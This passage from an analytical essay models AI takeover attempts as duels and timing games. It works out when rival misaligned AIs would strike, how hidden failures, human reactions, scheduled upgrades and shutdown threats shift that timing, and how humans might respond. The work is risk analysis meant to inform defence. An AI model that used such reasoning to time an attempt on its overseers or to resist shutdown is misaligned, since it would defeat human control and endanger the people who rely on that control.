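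a² + 4a − 2 = 0,

so a = √6 − 2 ≈ 0.449. The visible side uses a density of the same shape but also waits until t = 1 with a probability of about 0.18. It has more reason to hold back, because if it fails first, its rival hears of the failure and can wait for a certain success.

To find the value of the game, suppose the visible side acts at a, the earliest moment at which either side would act. It succeeds with probability a, and if it fails, the hidden side is sure to win. The hidden side's expected payoff is therefore (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a, or 5 − 2√6 ≈ 0.10. This is the value of the game because the visible side is indifferent among the moments it uses.

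The three versions can now be compared for two AIs with the curve t. The last column is a calculation from the equilibrium strategies.

| Whose failures the rival can see | Earliest attempt | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs' | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only one AI's | 0.449 | 0.08 |
| Neither AI's | 0.333 | 0.25 |

Being the hidden side is a modest advantage. The hidden AI takes over about 51% of the time and the visible one about 41%.

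The table also bears on whether a company that stops an attempt should let other AIs hear of it, which the company may be able to control. In the model, humans do better when other AIs don't hear, because an AI that learns of a rival's failure waits until it is certain to succeed, whereas an AI that doesn't know may act too early and fail. But this is a weak argument for keeping real incidents secret, because it assumes that humans learn nothing useful from a failure and that an AI which waits will eventually be unstoppable. If publishing an incident led other companies to improve their defences, humans could easily do better with publication than with secrecy.

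Teraoka mainly studies the duel in which either gun may be empty. The less likely the guns are to be loaded, the later the first shots come. If each gun is loaded with probability 1/2, independently of the other, Teraoka's equations give an earliest attempt at about 0.54 instead of 0.449. An AI that doubts whether it has a real competitor can therefore wait longer.

### Predicting the moment

When failures are hidden, a forecaster who knew both AIs' success curves could calculate only a range of possible times for an attempt and a probability distribution over them, rather than the exact time of the first attempt, as they could if failures were visible. For two equal AIs, the forecaster could rule out any attempt made before the chance of success reaches 1/3, and would expect each AI to have a 50% chance of making its attempt before that figure reaches 0.447.

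In equilibrium, every moment from 1/3 to 1 is equally good for the AI, so knowing more about its goals would not narrow down when it would attempt a takeover. If its choice depends on private facts, such as newly found security flaws, monitoring for those facts could reveal more about its timing than any model of its incentives.

This indifference is also a reason to doubt the exact distribution. An AI gains nothing by using the density 1/(4t³) against a rival that uses it, since any single moment in the range would serve it equally well. Using the density keeps the rival from gaining an advantage. If the rival were less careful or misjudged the curves, the AI would do better with some other timing. The lower limit of 1/3 is more reliable than the shape of the distribution, because an earlier attempt does strictly worse against a rival using the equilibrium density.

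In this model, no AI ever decides against an attempt, so a period of good behaviour would offer little reassurance. The density gives the chance that an AI that has not yet acted will do so while its success probability rises by another 0.01. That chance is about 7% at the start of the range, falls to about 5% when the success probability is near 0.58, and reaches roughly 12% at 0.9.

The timing can become predictable again if the AIs have only a few chances to act. Romanuke (2025), in *Pure Strategy Solutions of the Silent Duel on the Uniform Lattice*, notes that nobody could fully carry out the continuous solution, because any real sequence of actions is limited. He instead divides the duel into N evenly spaced moments, including the start and the end, and asks when acting at a fixed moment is an equilibrium. If the success probability equals the time, his conditions allow such an equilibrium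 when N is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7. With five or seven moments, both players act exactly halfway through. With six, or with eight or more, they have to randomise. An AI's timing might therefore be quite predictable if it could act only at rare openings, such as major upgrades to the systems it runs on, but not if openings were frequent.

Romanuke also scales the curve down, so that even an attempt at the last moment can fail. If there are N possible moments and the chance of success at the last one is at most 1/(N − 2), both players waiting until then is an equilibrium. With ten possible moments, the threshold is 0.125. At such low odds, a rival who acts one step earlier is so likely to fail that pre-empting the rival isn't worth the lower chance of success.

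None of the textbooks Kun consulted contained a full proof of Restrepo's general solution. They either stated that optimal strategies exist or covered only one or two bullets. *Optimal Time Moments in a Uniform 1-Bullet Silent Duel* (Romanuke, 2026) extends the discrete duel to accuracy that grows slowly at first and then ever faster, which might suit an AI whose progress speeds up its further progress. The best strategy can again be to fire at either a fixed moment or a random one, and scaling the whole accuracy curve up or down can shift the best moment.

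## Human defences that improve on a known schedule

The sum-to-one rule no longer holds if improving human defences mean that even a patient AI can never be certain of success. In the simplest case, every AI knows the schedule on which the defences improve, and nothing the AIs do changes it, not even a failed attempt. The duel then still has an equilibrium, but the threshold depends on the ceiling M, the highest success probability an AI can still reach.

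### Capability against defence

A simple formula can produce success curves of several shapes. Suppose an AI's capability C starts at 1 and doubles every year, the strength D of the defences starts at 4, and an attempt succeeds with probability C/(C + D).

- If the defences never improve, the success probability rises from 0.20 to 0.33 after one year and 0.50 after two, and it keeps rising towards 1.
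- If the defences start doubling every year after the first year, the success probability stays at 0.33.
- If the defences start tripling every year after the first year, the success probability peaks at 0.33, then falls to 0.25 after two years and 0.18 after three.

Before the peak, the last two curves have the same ceiling, 0.33. Yanovskaya's payoff formula for the noisy duel depends only on this number, so it gives the same payoff whether the curve levels off or peaks and then falls. It also applies to a curve that approaches its ceiling without reaching it. A lone AI with such a curve would have no best moment to act, because waiting longer would always help slightly, but any small penalty for delay would give it one.

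*Equilibria of a two-person non-zerosum noisy game of timing* (Pitchik, 1981) lists two memoranda by Blackwell, one from 1948 on the silent duel with arbitrary accuracy and one from 1949 on noisy duels in which accuracy can fall as well as rise. The thresholds below are calculated from Yanovskaya's formula.

### Two equal rivals under a ceiling

Take two AIs with the same success curve and let A be their current success probability. In the noisy duel, an AI that goes first expects A − (1 − A) · M, and one that lets its rival go first expects −A + (1 − A) · M. These are equal when A = (1 − A) · M, so both AIs act at

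A = M/(1 + M).

The same condition can be written as A/M = 1 − A. The left side is the AI's current chance of success as a fraction of its ceiling, and the right side is the chance that its rival would fail. When the ceiling is 1, this is the sum-to-one rule. When the ceiling is low, the rival would probably fail whenever it tried, so an AI can safely wait until it is close to its own best chance.

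In the silent duel, the earlier derivation still works if the random timing stops at a success probability of M instead of 1. The density again has the form k/x³, where x is the success probability at the moment of the attempt and a is its lowest value in use. The rival's payoff is zero at every success probability y from a to M if

k · (1/a − 1/M − 2) + y · (k/a + k/M − 1) = 0.

Both brackets must be zero, so the earliest attempt comes at a = M/(1 + 2M), and the density from there up to M is

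M/(2(1 + M)x³).

| Ceiling M | Threshold, failures visible | Share of the ceiling | Earliest attempt, failures hidden | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.286 | 71% | 0.222 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 91% | 0.083 | 83% |

As the ceiling falls, the AIs act at lower success probabilities, but closer to the highest they will ever reach. Rivalry makes two AIs with a ceiling of 1 give up half of their final success probability, while two with a ceiling of 0.1 give up less than a tenth of theirs when failures are visible.

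The defences can delay the attempts or bring them forward, depending on how they create the ceiling. If the defences slow the AIs throughout, so that the curve is 0.4t instead of t, the AIs reach the threshold of 0.286 at t ≈ 0.71, later than the t = 0.5 of the classic duel. If the defences leave the curve at t until it reaches 0.4 and then hold it there, the AIs act at t ≈ 0.29. The chance that humans eventually lose control is the same in both cases.

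When failures are visible, that chance is 2M/(1 + M), because each AI wins with probability M/(1 + M). When failures are hidden, each attempt succeeds with average probability M/(1 + M), so both fail with probability 1/(1 + M)².

| Ceiling M | Takeover by a lone AI | Two rivals, failures visible | Two rivals, failures hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 57% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 17% |

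When the ceiling is low, hiding failures hardly matters, because an AI that sees its rival fail gains little by waiting longer. Adding a second AI matters more as the ceiling falls, and nearly doubles the risk when the ceiling is 0.1.

Cegielski (1986), in *Tactical problems involving uncertain actions*, solved silent duels with a ceiling on accuracy, for any number of shots on each side and final accuracies strictly between 0 and 1. The paper also interprets these duels as ones in which each player is unsure how many of its shots will work at all. An AI with a ceiling of 0.4 is in the same position as one whose plan has a 60% chance of containing a fatal flaw it cannot detect, but whose attempt would otherwise eventually be certain to succeed.

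In these silent-duel figures, a double failure is scored halfway between a win and a loss. Garnaev (2000), in *Games of Timing*, instead gives the players nothing if both fail. Under that scoring, when failures are hidden and the ceiling is 0.4, the earliest attempt comes at 0.27 instead of 0.22, and the chance of a takeover is 54%. When failures are visible, the scoring makes no difference for equal AIs.

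### Unequal ceilings

Two AIs may face different defences. Suppose AI 1 has a ceiling of 0.4 and AI 2 has a ceiling of 0.1, failures are visible, and each AI cares only about winning. They progress at the same pace, so that at any moment both have reached the same fraction u of their ceilings. Each AI is willing to go first once u is at least the chance that its rival would fail:

- For AI 1, u = 1 − 0.1u, so u ≈ 0.91.
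- For AI 2, u = 1 − 0.4u, so u ≈ 0.71.

AI 2 would rather go first than second once u reaches 0.71, but it can delay as long as AI 1 still prefers to wait. It therefore acts just before u reaches 0.91, when its success probability is about 0.09. If it fails, AI 1 waits until its own chance of success peaks at 0.4. The total risk of takeover is about 45%.

Here the weaker AI, AI 2, makes the first attempt, whereas in the earlier examples with three unequal rivals the strongest did. AI 2 moves first because it has a lot to fear from AI 1, which has little to fear from a rival that will probably fail. Even if only weak systems had attempted a takeover so far, stronger ones might still be planning one.

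Motives also start to matter. In the classic noisy duel, the gain G from winning and the loss L from a rival's win had no effect on the timing. With ceilings M₁ and M₂, AI 1's advantage from going first is

G · [A₁ − (1 − A₂) · M₁] + L · [A₂ − (1 − A₁) · M₂].

If the AIs have the same curve, the two brackets are equal and motives don't affect the timing, as before. If the curves differ, the brackets reach zero at different moments. In the example, AI 1 is willing to go first at a success probability of 0.36 if it cares only about winning, 0.34 if it weighs the gain and the loss equally, and 0.29 if it cares almost entirely about stopping AI 2. A forecaster would therefore need to know something about the AIs' goals as well as their success curves.

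### Many rivals

For n equal AIs in a noisy common-target contest, the threshold comes from working backwards, as it did without a ceiling. Let V(n) be each AI's chance of winning when n of them remain. A single remaining AI waits for its ceiling, so V(1) = M. With n remaining, an AI that goes first at success probability s wins with probability s, and one that lets another go first wins with probability (1 − s) · V(n − 1). Setting these equal gives

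1/s = 1 + 1/V(n − 1).

At this threshold, going first and waiting are equally good, so V(n) = s. Each extra rival therefore adds 1 to the reciprocal, which starts at 1/M. The threshold and the total probability of a takeover are

s = M/(1 + (n − 1)M) and nM/(1 + (n − 1)M).

With M = 1, the threshold is the 1/n found earlier, and a takeover is certain. With a ceiling of 0.1, the results are as follows:

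| Equal AIs, ceiling 0.1 | Success probability at the first attempt | Chance of a takeover | Chance of a takeover if each waited for its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.091 | 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.071 | 36% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.053 | 53% | 65% |
| 20 | 0.034 | 69% | 88% |

The last column assumes that every AI makes its attempt at a success probability of 0.1 unless another has already succeeded. Rivalry helps humans a little here because it leads the AIs to make weaker attempts, but the number of AIs has a much larger effect. If defences hold each AI to a 10% chance of success, humans are still more likely than not to lose control when there are ten AIs. To keep the total risk from ten equal rivals at 10%, the defences would have to hold each AI to about 1.1%.

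Adding rivals also restores some of the incentive to pre-empt. When each AI's chance of success has a ceiling of 0.1, two AIs act at 91% of that ceiling and ten act at 53%. With enough rivals, a takeover becomes almost certain for any ceiling above zero, even if each attempt has little chance of success.

Hiding failed attempts changes little when ten AIs compete. Alpern and Howard's argument assumes that an AI that waits long enough is certain to succeed. If each AI's chance of success is instead capped at 0.1, and no AI receives anything when all fail, the ten AIs start making attempts once that chance reaches 0.052, and the total risk of a takeover is 52%.

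All these totals depend on the attempts being independent, which may be the weakest assumption in the calculation. A success probability of 0.1 could mean that each attempt faces new obstacles and has a one in ten chance of overcoming them. It could also mean that the defences have a 10% chance of containing a flaw that any of the AIs could exploit, so that the AIs succeed or fail together and ten are no more dangerous than one. Real defences probably lie between these extremes, since companies share some software and methods. The model's 53% for ten rivals at this ceiling is therefore better read as the risk from ten unrelated attempts than as a forecast.

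### An announced upgrade

Suppose humans announce a security upgrade for a fixed date. Two equal AIs, whose failures would be visible, each have a success probability that reaches 0.4 just before the upgrade and never exceeds 0.3 after it. Without the upgrade, this probability would have risen to 1.

A lone AI would act just before the upgrade, at 0.4. Two rivals have a ceiling of 0.4, so they act when their success probability reaches 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.286, instead of waiting for 0.5 as they would have done without the upgrade. If the first fails, the other waits until just before the upgrade and succeeds with probability 0.4. The total risk is

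0.286 + 0.714 × 0.4 ≈ 0.57.

The upgrade brings the attempts forward but lowers the risk from 100% to 57%. In the model, the AI would have made its attempt anyway, later and with a better chance of success. An observer who saw an attempt soon after the announcement might wrongly conclude that the announcement had made matters worse.

Announcing the upgrade early is also better than announcing it late. If humans announce it when the success probability is 0.2, the AIs keep waiting until the probability reaches 0.286. If they announce it at 0.35, each AI immediately wants to go first. The first then succeeds with probability 0.35 and the second, if it gets the chance, with probability 0.4, so the probability that one of them succeeds is 0.61.

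Not announcing the upgrade at all may be better still, because the AIs may then wait past their best opportunity. Suppose they expect no upgrade and are waiting for a success probability of 0.5. The upgrade arrives when they have reached 0.4 and cuts their success probability to 0.2, after which it slowly recovers to 0.3. With a ceiling of 0.3, the AIs now act at 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.23, and the total risk is 46%. A lone AI would have succeeded with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4.

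Defences may also improve in repeated steps, with AIs catching up between upgrades. Suppose an attempt's probability of success climbs to 0.25 before one upgrade, drops, and climbs to 0.3 before the next, after which it stays low. A lone AI would wait and act at 0.3. Two rivals have a threshold of 0.23, which they reach before the first upgrade, so one of them acts then. If it fails, the other waits for the second opportunity. Rivalry can make the first attempt happen a whole upgrade cycle earlier, even though the probabilities of success at the two peaks differ only slightly.

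### An opening that may close at any moment

Humans cannot keep surprising AIs that know surprises are possible, because such AIs would take into account that any day might be their last chance. This situation can be modelled as a contest with random termination. Teraoka studied such contests in 1983, and Saito and Dohi bring his results together with later ones and extend them.

In these contests, the chance to win disappears for everyone at a random time. Nobody knows the time in advance, but every player knows its distribution. H(t) is the probability that it has come by time t. In takeover terms, it could be the day on which humans finish a defence that no AI can get past. An attempt planned for time t therefore succeeds, if no rival has succeeded first, with probability

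K(t) = (1 − H(t)) · A(t).

The first factor falls and the second rises, so K(t) has a peak even if A(t) rises to 1. A lone AI acts at that peak. If A(t) = t and the closing time is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then K(t) = t(1 − t), which peaks at t = 0.5. The opportunity is still open then in half of cases, and the AI succeeds in half of those, so its overall chance of success is 0.25.

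With two rivals whose failures are visible, pre-emption begins when going first is as good as letting the rival go first and then waiting for the peak. If the peak comes at time m, pre-emption starts at the time b that satisfies

K(b) = (1 − A(b)) · K(m).

In the example, this becomes b(1 − b) = (1 − b) · 0.25, so b = 0.25, which is half as long as a lone AI would wait. Saito and Dohi do not solve the noisy contest for two exactly equal players. If Ha's coin toss decides who acts slightly earlier, it is an equilibrium for both AIs to plan to act at 0.25. An AI that waited longer would win with probability 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19, the same as if it had gone first.

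The table gives the results for two equal AIs with the curve t and three closing patterns. The earliest moments for hidden failures come from Saito and Dohi. The thresholds for visible failures come from applying their condition with the coin toss.

| Chance that the opening has closed by time t | Lone AI acts at | Two rivals, failures visible | Two rivals, failures hidden | Takeover risk: lone, visible, hidden |
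|---|---|---|---|---|
| t² (tends to close late) | 0.58 | 0.30 | from 0.27 | 38%, 54%, 50% |
| t (any moment equally likely) | 0.50 | 0.25 | from 0.23 | 25%, 38%, 35% |
| 1 − (1 − t)² (tends to close early) | 0.33 | 0.18 | from 0.17 | 15%, 24%, 23% |

As with a fixed upgrade, faster defences produce earlier attempts and fewer takeovers.

Humans are also better off if an AI doesn't know when its opportunity will close, because it must then choose between acting while it is weak and gambling that the opportunity will last. If the opportunity closed at exactly t = 0.5, a lone AI would act just before then and succeed 50% of the time. Two rivals would act from t = 1/3, and one of them would take over 67% of the time. If the closing time is instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its average is still 0.5, but the risk of takeover falls to 25% with a lone AI and 38% with two rivals.

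This advantage does not depend on the uniform distribution. If A(t) = t, a lone AI's overall chance at time t is t multiplied by the probability that the opening lasts beyond t. By Markov's inequality, this product is at most the average closing time. So with this curve, an uncertain date is never worse for humans than a known date equal to that average. An uncertain date can be worse if the curve is very steep near the end, because a small chance of a long delay may then greatly raise the AI's overall chance.

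### Which equilibrium the AIs would play

Teraoka's noisy contest with random termination has infinitely many equilibria when tied players each collect the full prize. If two equal players have a success probability of t at time t, and the closing time is uniformly distributed, attempts could begin at any time after 0.25, up to and including 0.5. Both players prefer the later equilibria, in which each can expect close to 0.25 of the prize instead of 0.19. AIs with incompatible goals could not both collect the full prize, and without that double prize the late equilibria no longer hold.

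Saito and Dohi extend the analysis to ties worth no more than an ordinary win. If the players become willing to go first at different times, there are still infinitely many equilibria, but the first attempt comes at the same time in all of them. Suppose AI 1 has the curve t², AI 2 has the curve t, and the closing time is uniform. AI 2 is willing to go first from time 0.333 and AI 1 from 0.385, so AI 2 waits until 0.385 and then acts. The equilibria differ only in what AI 1 would do if AI 2 did not act then. AI 1 would choose a random time after 0.385, and the latest time it might choose can vary without changing either player's expected payoff.

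A forecaster could therefore still predict the first attempt and would be uncertain only about a plan that AI 1 never carries out. Some noisy timing games have no equilibrium when one player's gain is not the other's loss. Pitchik gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist.

### When each AI waits for its own peak

Rivals do not always pre-empt each other. Suppose AI 2 reaches its peak at time m₂, before AI 1 reaches its own at m₁. AI 1 could act just before AI 2 does, or it could let AI 2 make its attempt and hope that it fails. Saito and Dohi show that each player simply acts at its own peak if

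(1 − A₂(m₂)) · K₁(m₁) ≥ K₁(m₂).

The left side is what AI 1 expects if it waits for its own peak, and the right side is what it expects from acting at AI 2's peak, before AI 2 does. If waiting is at least as good, AI 2 faces no threat and acts as if it were alone. The same strategies form an equilibrium whether failures are visible or hidden, because AI 1 plans to act at its own peak in any case.

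In one example, AI 1 has the success curve t³, AI 2 has the success curve t, and the opening tends to close early. AI 2's chance of winning peaks at t = 0.33 and AI 1's at t = 0.6. AI 1 would have a 1.6% chance of winning if it acted just before AI 2 and a 2.3% chance if it waited, so it waits. AI 2 wins with probability 14.8%, the same as without a rival.

Two equal AIs can never meet this condition because their peaks coincide. An AI that lets its rival go first at the peak accepts a chance that the rival succeeds and gains nothing in return. For the condition to hold, one AI has to develop much later than the other or face defences that peak at a different time.

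The same test applies when the schedule is fixed and known. Suppose two companies plan upgrades for different dates. AI 2 can reach a success probability of 0.4 before its company's upgrade. AI 1 is at 0.15 by then and can reach 0.3 before its own company's later upgrade. If AI 1 waits, it wins with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which is more than 0.15, so neither AI acts early. The total risk is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%. If AI 1 had already reached 0.25 at AI 2's peak, it would prefer to go first, and AI 2 would have to act before its own best moment.

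An AI can also wait for its peak if its rival cannot act first. Saito and Dohi analyse this as a contest between a leader and a follower, in which the follower can shoot only at the same time as the leader or afterwards. The leader always waits for its own peak. In an example with the curves t and t² and a uniform closing time, the weaker player's expected payoff is 0.148 as leader, compared with 0.075 in a contest where either player can go first and only the weaker player's failure would be visible. Both players would prefer to lead. An AI might be the leader if its rival had not yet been deployed, or had no access to the systems it would need for an attempt.

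## Human defences that respond to a failed attempt

In the classic noisy duel, if one player misses, the other is sure to win. A failed takeover attempt by one AI could instead leave a rival AI worse off, because humans who had just stopped the first might restrict what other AIs can access, check their work more closely, or shut some of them down.

The reaction factor r is the fraction of its success probability that a waiting AI keeps after a rival's failed attempt. If r = 0.5, the failure halves the success probability of every later attempt. If r = 1, humans do not react, and if r = 0, their reaction leaves the waiting AI with no chance of ever succeeding.

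### The threshold with a reaction

*On a Three-Person Marksmanship Contest* credits Sakaguchi with solving the two-player common-target contest, in which defences do not respond to a failed attempt. When they do respond, Saito and Dohi's condition for the noisy version still applies, except that a player's best chance of success after a rival fails drops from the ceiling M to rM. The results below use this modified condition.

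If two equal AIs both have a current success probability of A, going first and going second are equally good when

A = (1 − A) · rM,

so the threshold is

A = rM/(1 + rM).

The first AI succeeds with this probability. If it fails, the second waits for its reduced ceiling and succeeds with probability rM. At the threshold each AI has the same overall chance of taking over, so the total risk is

2rM/(1 + rM).

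With M = 1, the results are:

| Reaction factor r | Threshold for the first attempt | Second AI's best chance after a failure | Total risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | 1/6 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the AIs expect humans to react strongly to a failed attempt, they act earlier, because they gain less by letting a rival go first. Their attempts are weaker as a result, and so is any attempt that follows a failure. Humans would see more failed attempts and lose control less often.

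The last row is a limiting case. An AI that gets nothing from going second prefers to go first however poor its odds, so each player tries to act before the other, and the first attempt comes so early that it is hopeless. A real AI would probably not give up its position for a negligible chance, especially if it received something for holding back.

The AIs would also do better if they could trust each other. With r = 0.2, each takes over with probability 1/6. If they agreed to wait until success was certain and then tossed a coin for the only attempt, each would take over with probability 1/2. But either could break the agreement by attempting a takeover just before then, and would almost certainly succeed. If the AIs could make the agreement binding, the total risk would return to 100%, so humans benefit here from the AIs' distrust of each other.

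One AI alone would wait until its chance of success reached its ceiling, M. A human reaction can make two rivals less dangerous than that lone AI if r is below 1/(2 − M). Any reaction is enough when M = 1, but when M = 0.1, the reaction has to cut the second AI's chances roughly in half.

### If the AIs misjudge the reaction

The AIs act early only if they foresee the reaction. Suppose M = 1 and they are wrong about what humans will do:

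| | Humans react (r = 0.2) | Humans do not react (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AIs expect r = 0.2 and act at 0.17 | 33% | 100% |
| AIs expect r = 1 and act at 0.50 | 60% | 100% |

A reaction still helps if the AIs don't expect it, but about 40% of its possible benefit comes from their expecting it. By contrast, surprise could work in humans' favour with a scheduled security upgrade, because the upgrade would catch AIs that are still waiting. A reaction comes only after one of the AIs has made a strong attempt.

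An empty threat doesn't reduce the total risk in this table, because the second AI can see that defences haven't changed and wait until success is certain. It helps a little when the ceiling is lower. With M = 0.4 and no real reaction, AIs that wrongly expect r = 0.2 make their first attempt at 0.07 instead of 0.29, and the total risk falls from 57% to 44%.

Humans may also need weeks to react to a failed attempt, and a second AI could use that time. If the first AI acted when its chance of success was 0.5 because nobody expected a reaction, the second could strike immediately, also at 0.5, before its chance fell to 0.2. The total risk that one of them succeeds would then be 75% instead of 60%. AIs that foresee the reaction have no reason to rush. The first acts at 0.17, and the second does slightly better by waiting until its chance reaches 0.2 under the tighter defences than by striking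 immediately.

### Whether humans notice, and whether the reaction works

Humans can't react to a failure they don't notice. Suppose the rival AI always learns of a failed attempt but humans notice only half the time, and r is 0.2 when they do. The waiting AI therefore keeps an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its chance of success. With M = 1, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.375 and the total risk from 33% to 75%.

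The reaction factor also helps determine whether a company should publish a failed attempt. If the company keeps the failure secret from everyone else, including other AIs, and nobody reacts, the earlier silent-duel result applies and the total risk is 75% when M = 1. If it publishes, the risk is 2r/(1 + r), which is below 75% when r is below 0.6. Publication is therefore better if it leads other companies to cut their own AIs' chances by more than 40%. With a ceiling of 0.1, a cut of about 5% is enough, because secrecy lowers the risk very little in that case.

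The reaction has to reach every company. Suppose a failure by AI 2 would lead to strict measures against AI 1, leaving it with r = 0.2, but a failure by AI 1 would barely affect AI 2, leaving it with r = 0.9. With equal curves and M = 1, AI 2 won't go first until its success probability reaches 0.47, so AI 1 can wait until just before then. The total risk is 95%, the same as if both failures led to the weak reaction.

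Companies may not react strongly to a failed attempt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between developers and examines the common prediction that a "warning shot", a limited disaster, would make them put safety first. In its model, a disaster harms a developer equally whether it leads the race or follows, so the harm doesn't affect its choice between the two. A warning shot may therefore convince everyone that a disaster would be worse than they had thought without reducing the pressure to deploy first. It changes the race only if it is severe enough to produce new rules, such as liability for harm, that alter the developers' payoffs.

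That argument concerns whether developers slow down, but r could fall even if they kept racing, provided they monitored their systems better. Better monitoring takes time and money, though, and a developer afraid of falling behind might cut it back once alarm about the failed attempt had faded.

### More than two rivals

With a fixed ceiling and no reaction, adding AIs always raised the total risk. A reaction can reverse this, depending on whether it happens once or after every failure. If only the first failure produces a reaction, the total risk for n equal AIs is nrM/(1 + (n − 1)rM). If every failure multiplies the remaining AIs' chances by r, the same formula applies with rM replaced by M multiplied by r n − 1 times. With M = 1 and r = 0.5:

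| Equal AIs | Total risk, reaction to the first failure only | Total risk, reaction to every failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 2% |

The last column is probably too optimistic. It requires humans to halve the danger nine times, and all ten AIs to anticipate this and therefore make very weak attempts. Humans would probably make the easiest security improvements after the first attempt, leaving only harder ones for later. But the gap between the columns is large enough that the response to a second or third incident could matter as much as the response to the first.

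### When a failure helps the next AI

A failed attempt might instead damage the defences. It could disable monitoring systems, occupy the people who would deal with a second attack, or reveal a weakness that another AI could use. In the model, r is then greater than 1.

With M = 0.4 and r = 1.5, the second AI's best chance after a failure rises to 0.6. The threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.375, and the total risk from 57% to 75%. The AIs wait longer because each benefits if the other fails first and weakens the defences.

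If r is greater than 1/(1 − M), neither AI wants to go first, even at its ceiling. This threshold is about 1.67 for M = 0.4 and 1.11 for M = 0.1. Above it, the contest becomes a war of attrition, with each AI hoping the other will go first. A long quiet period could therefore mean that several AIs are waiting for another to try and fail.

### Humans as a duellist

Humans can also act first by shutting an AI down before it attempts a takeover. This can be modelled as a duel between humans and one misaligned AI whose success curve rises to 1. If the shutdown fails, the AI waits until it is certain to succeed. If the AI's attempt fails, humans shut it down.

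Let S be the probability that a shutdown would work, and A the probability that a takeover attempt would succeed. Humans keep control with probability S if they go first and 1 − A if the AI does. Each side therefore prefers to go first once S + A exceeds 1, as in the classic noisy duel.

Unlike a duellist's aim, S may fall over time. Early on, an AI may run only on machines its developer controls. Later it may have copies elsewhere, and hospitals or banks may depend on it. Suppose that over a year S falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while A rises from 0.05 to 0.4. If humans act today, they keep control with probability 0.9. The AI has no reason to pre-empt them, since it would survive the shutdown with probability 0.1 but succeed in its own attempt with probability only 0.05. After a year, humans keep control with probability 0.7 if they act first. But an AI that sees the shutdown coming would rather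 act before it, which reduces the humans' chance of keeping control to 0.6.

Waiting would help humans only if the AI made a premature attempt, and in this model it has no reason to. But the calculation assumes that the AI is misaligned. If the chance of that is 5%, waiting a year before a shutdown adds at most 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5 percentage points, to the risk of takeover. Humans might accept this in exchange for a year of useful work and a chance to learn more about the system.

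The threat of a shutdown can give an AI a reason to attempt a takeover. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that earns a reward of 1 at every step until humans shut it down. The AI can remove that risk by seizing control, but doing so brings a one-time loss of reward. Suppose it values each step's reward at 99% of the previous one's. If humans shut it down with probability 1% per step, cooperation is worth about 50 and takeover about 99 before subtracting the loss, so takeover is the better choice if the loss is less than about 49. By the same formula, a shutdown probability of 0.1% lowers that limit to about 8, and with no risk of shutdown the AI has nothing to gain from takeover.

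Saklakov also proves that if the AI loses nothing by confronting humans, and both sides know each other's incentives, no peaceful equilibrium is stable. Either the AI attacks, or humans foresee the attack and shut the AI down. The model assumes that a takeover never fails, which removes the main reason for an AI to wait. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, the AI in the 1% example would need a success probability of at least 0.51 for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside.

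Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the result as a security dilemma. Humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects them to try to shut it down, and both may want to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI might try to eliminate humans because it saw them as a threat to its existence. Totschnig says earlier writers neglected this motive and worried instead that an AI might cause a catastrophe while carrying out its assigned objective.

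### Goldstein's argument about power shifts

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) asks why the two sides would not make a deal instead of fighting. The paper starts from the bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide a pot of resources and fighting destroys part of it. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each expects to get 40% of the original pot by fighting. Both sides would therefore do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40%.

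War can still happen if the two sides disagree about who would win, or if one cannot trust the other to keep a bargain. Goldstein argues that both problems are unusually likely between humans and AIs. The trust problem matters most for timing, because a side whose power is growing can later demand better terms. The declining side can foresee this and may attack while still ahead. The rising side may foresee that attack and strike first.

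Goldstein describes this with two rounds of bargaining but gives no numbers. Suppose the pot is 1 in each round, war destroys 20% of whatever is left to divide, and the winner of a war in the first round also takes the second pot. Suppose also that humans would win a war with probability 0.9 in the first round and 0.2 in the second.

- If humans fight now, they expect 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44.
- If they make peace now, the most they can get in the first round is the whole pot, worth 1. In the second round the AI could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from war, so it will leave them at most 0.36. Their total is at most 1.36.

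Even if the AI gave up everything in the first round, it could not secure peace. Humans would also need to count on getting more than 0.44 in the second round, and by then the AI would have no reason to keep a promise to give them that much. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 0.5, they could get up to 0.6 in the second round, and a deal would be possible. Whether peace can hold therefore depends on how far the humans' chance of winning falls.

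Goldstein expects a large shift because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may come to speed up their own development. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they leave no time to adjust a bargain gradually. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a preventive attack.

Some bargains would shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would become weaker, and humans who allowed an AI to improve itself would make it stronger. Goldstein compares such disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive military advantage.

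The argument applies to AIs with roughly human-level power. Goldstein sets aside much stronger systems because they wouldn't bargain with humans, just as people don't bargain with ants when they step on an anthill. In duel terms, the argument covers the period when neither S nor A is close to 0 or 1.

### Goldstein's remedies

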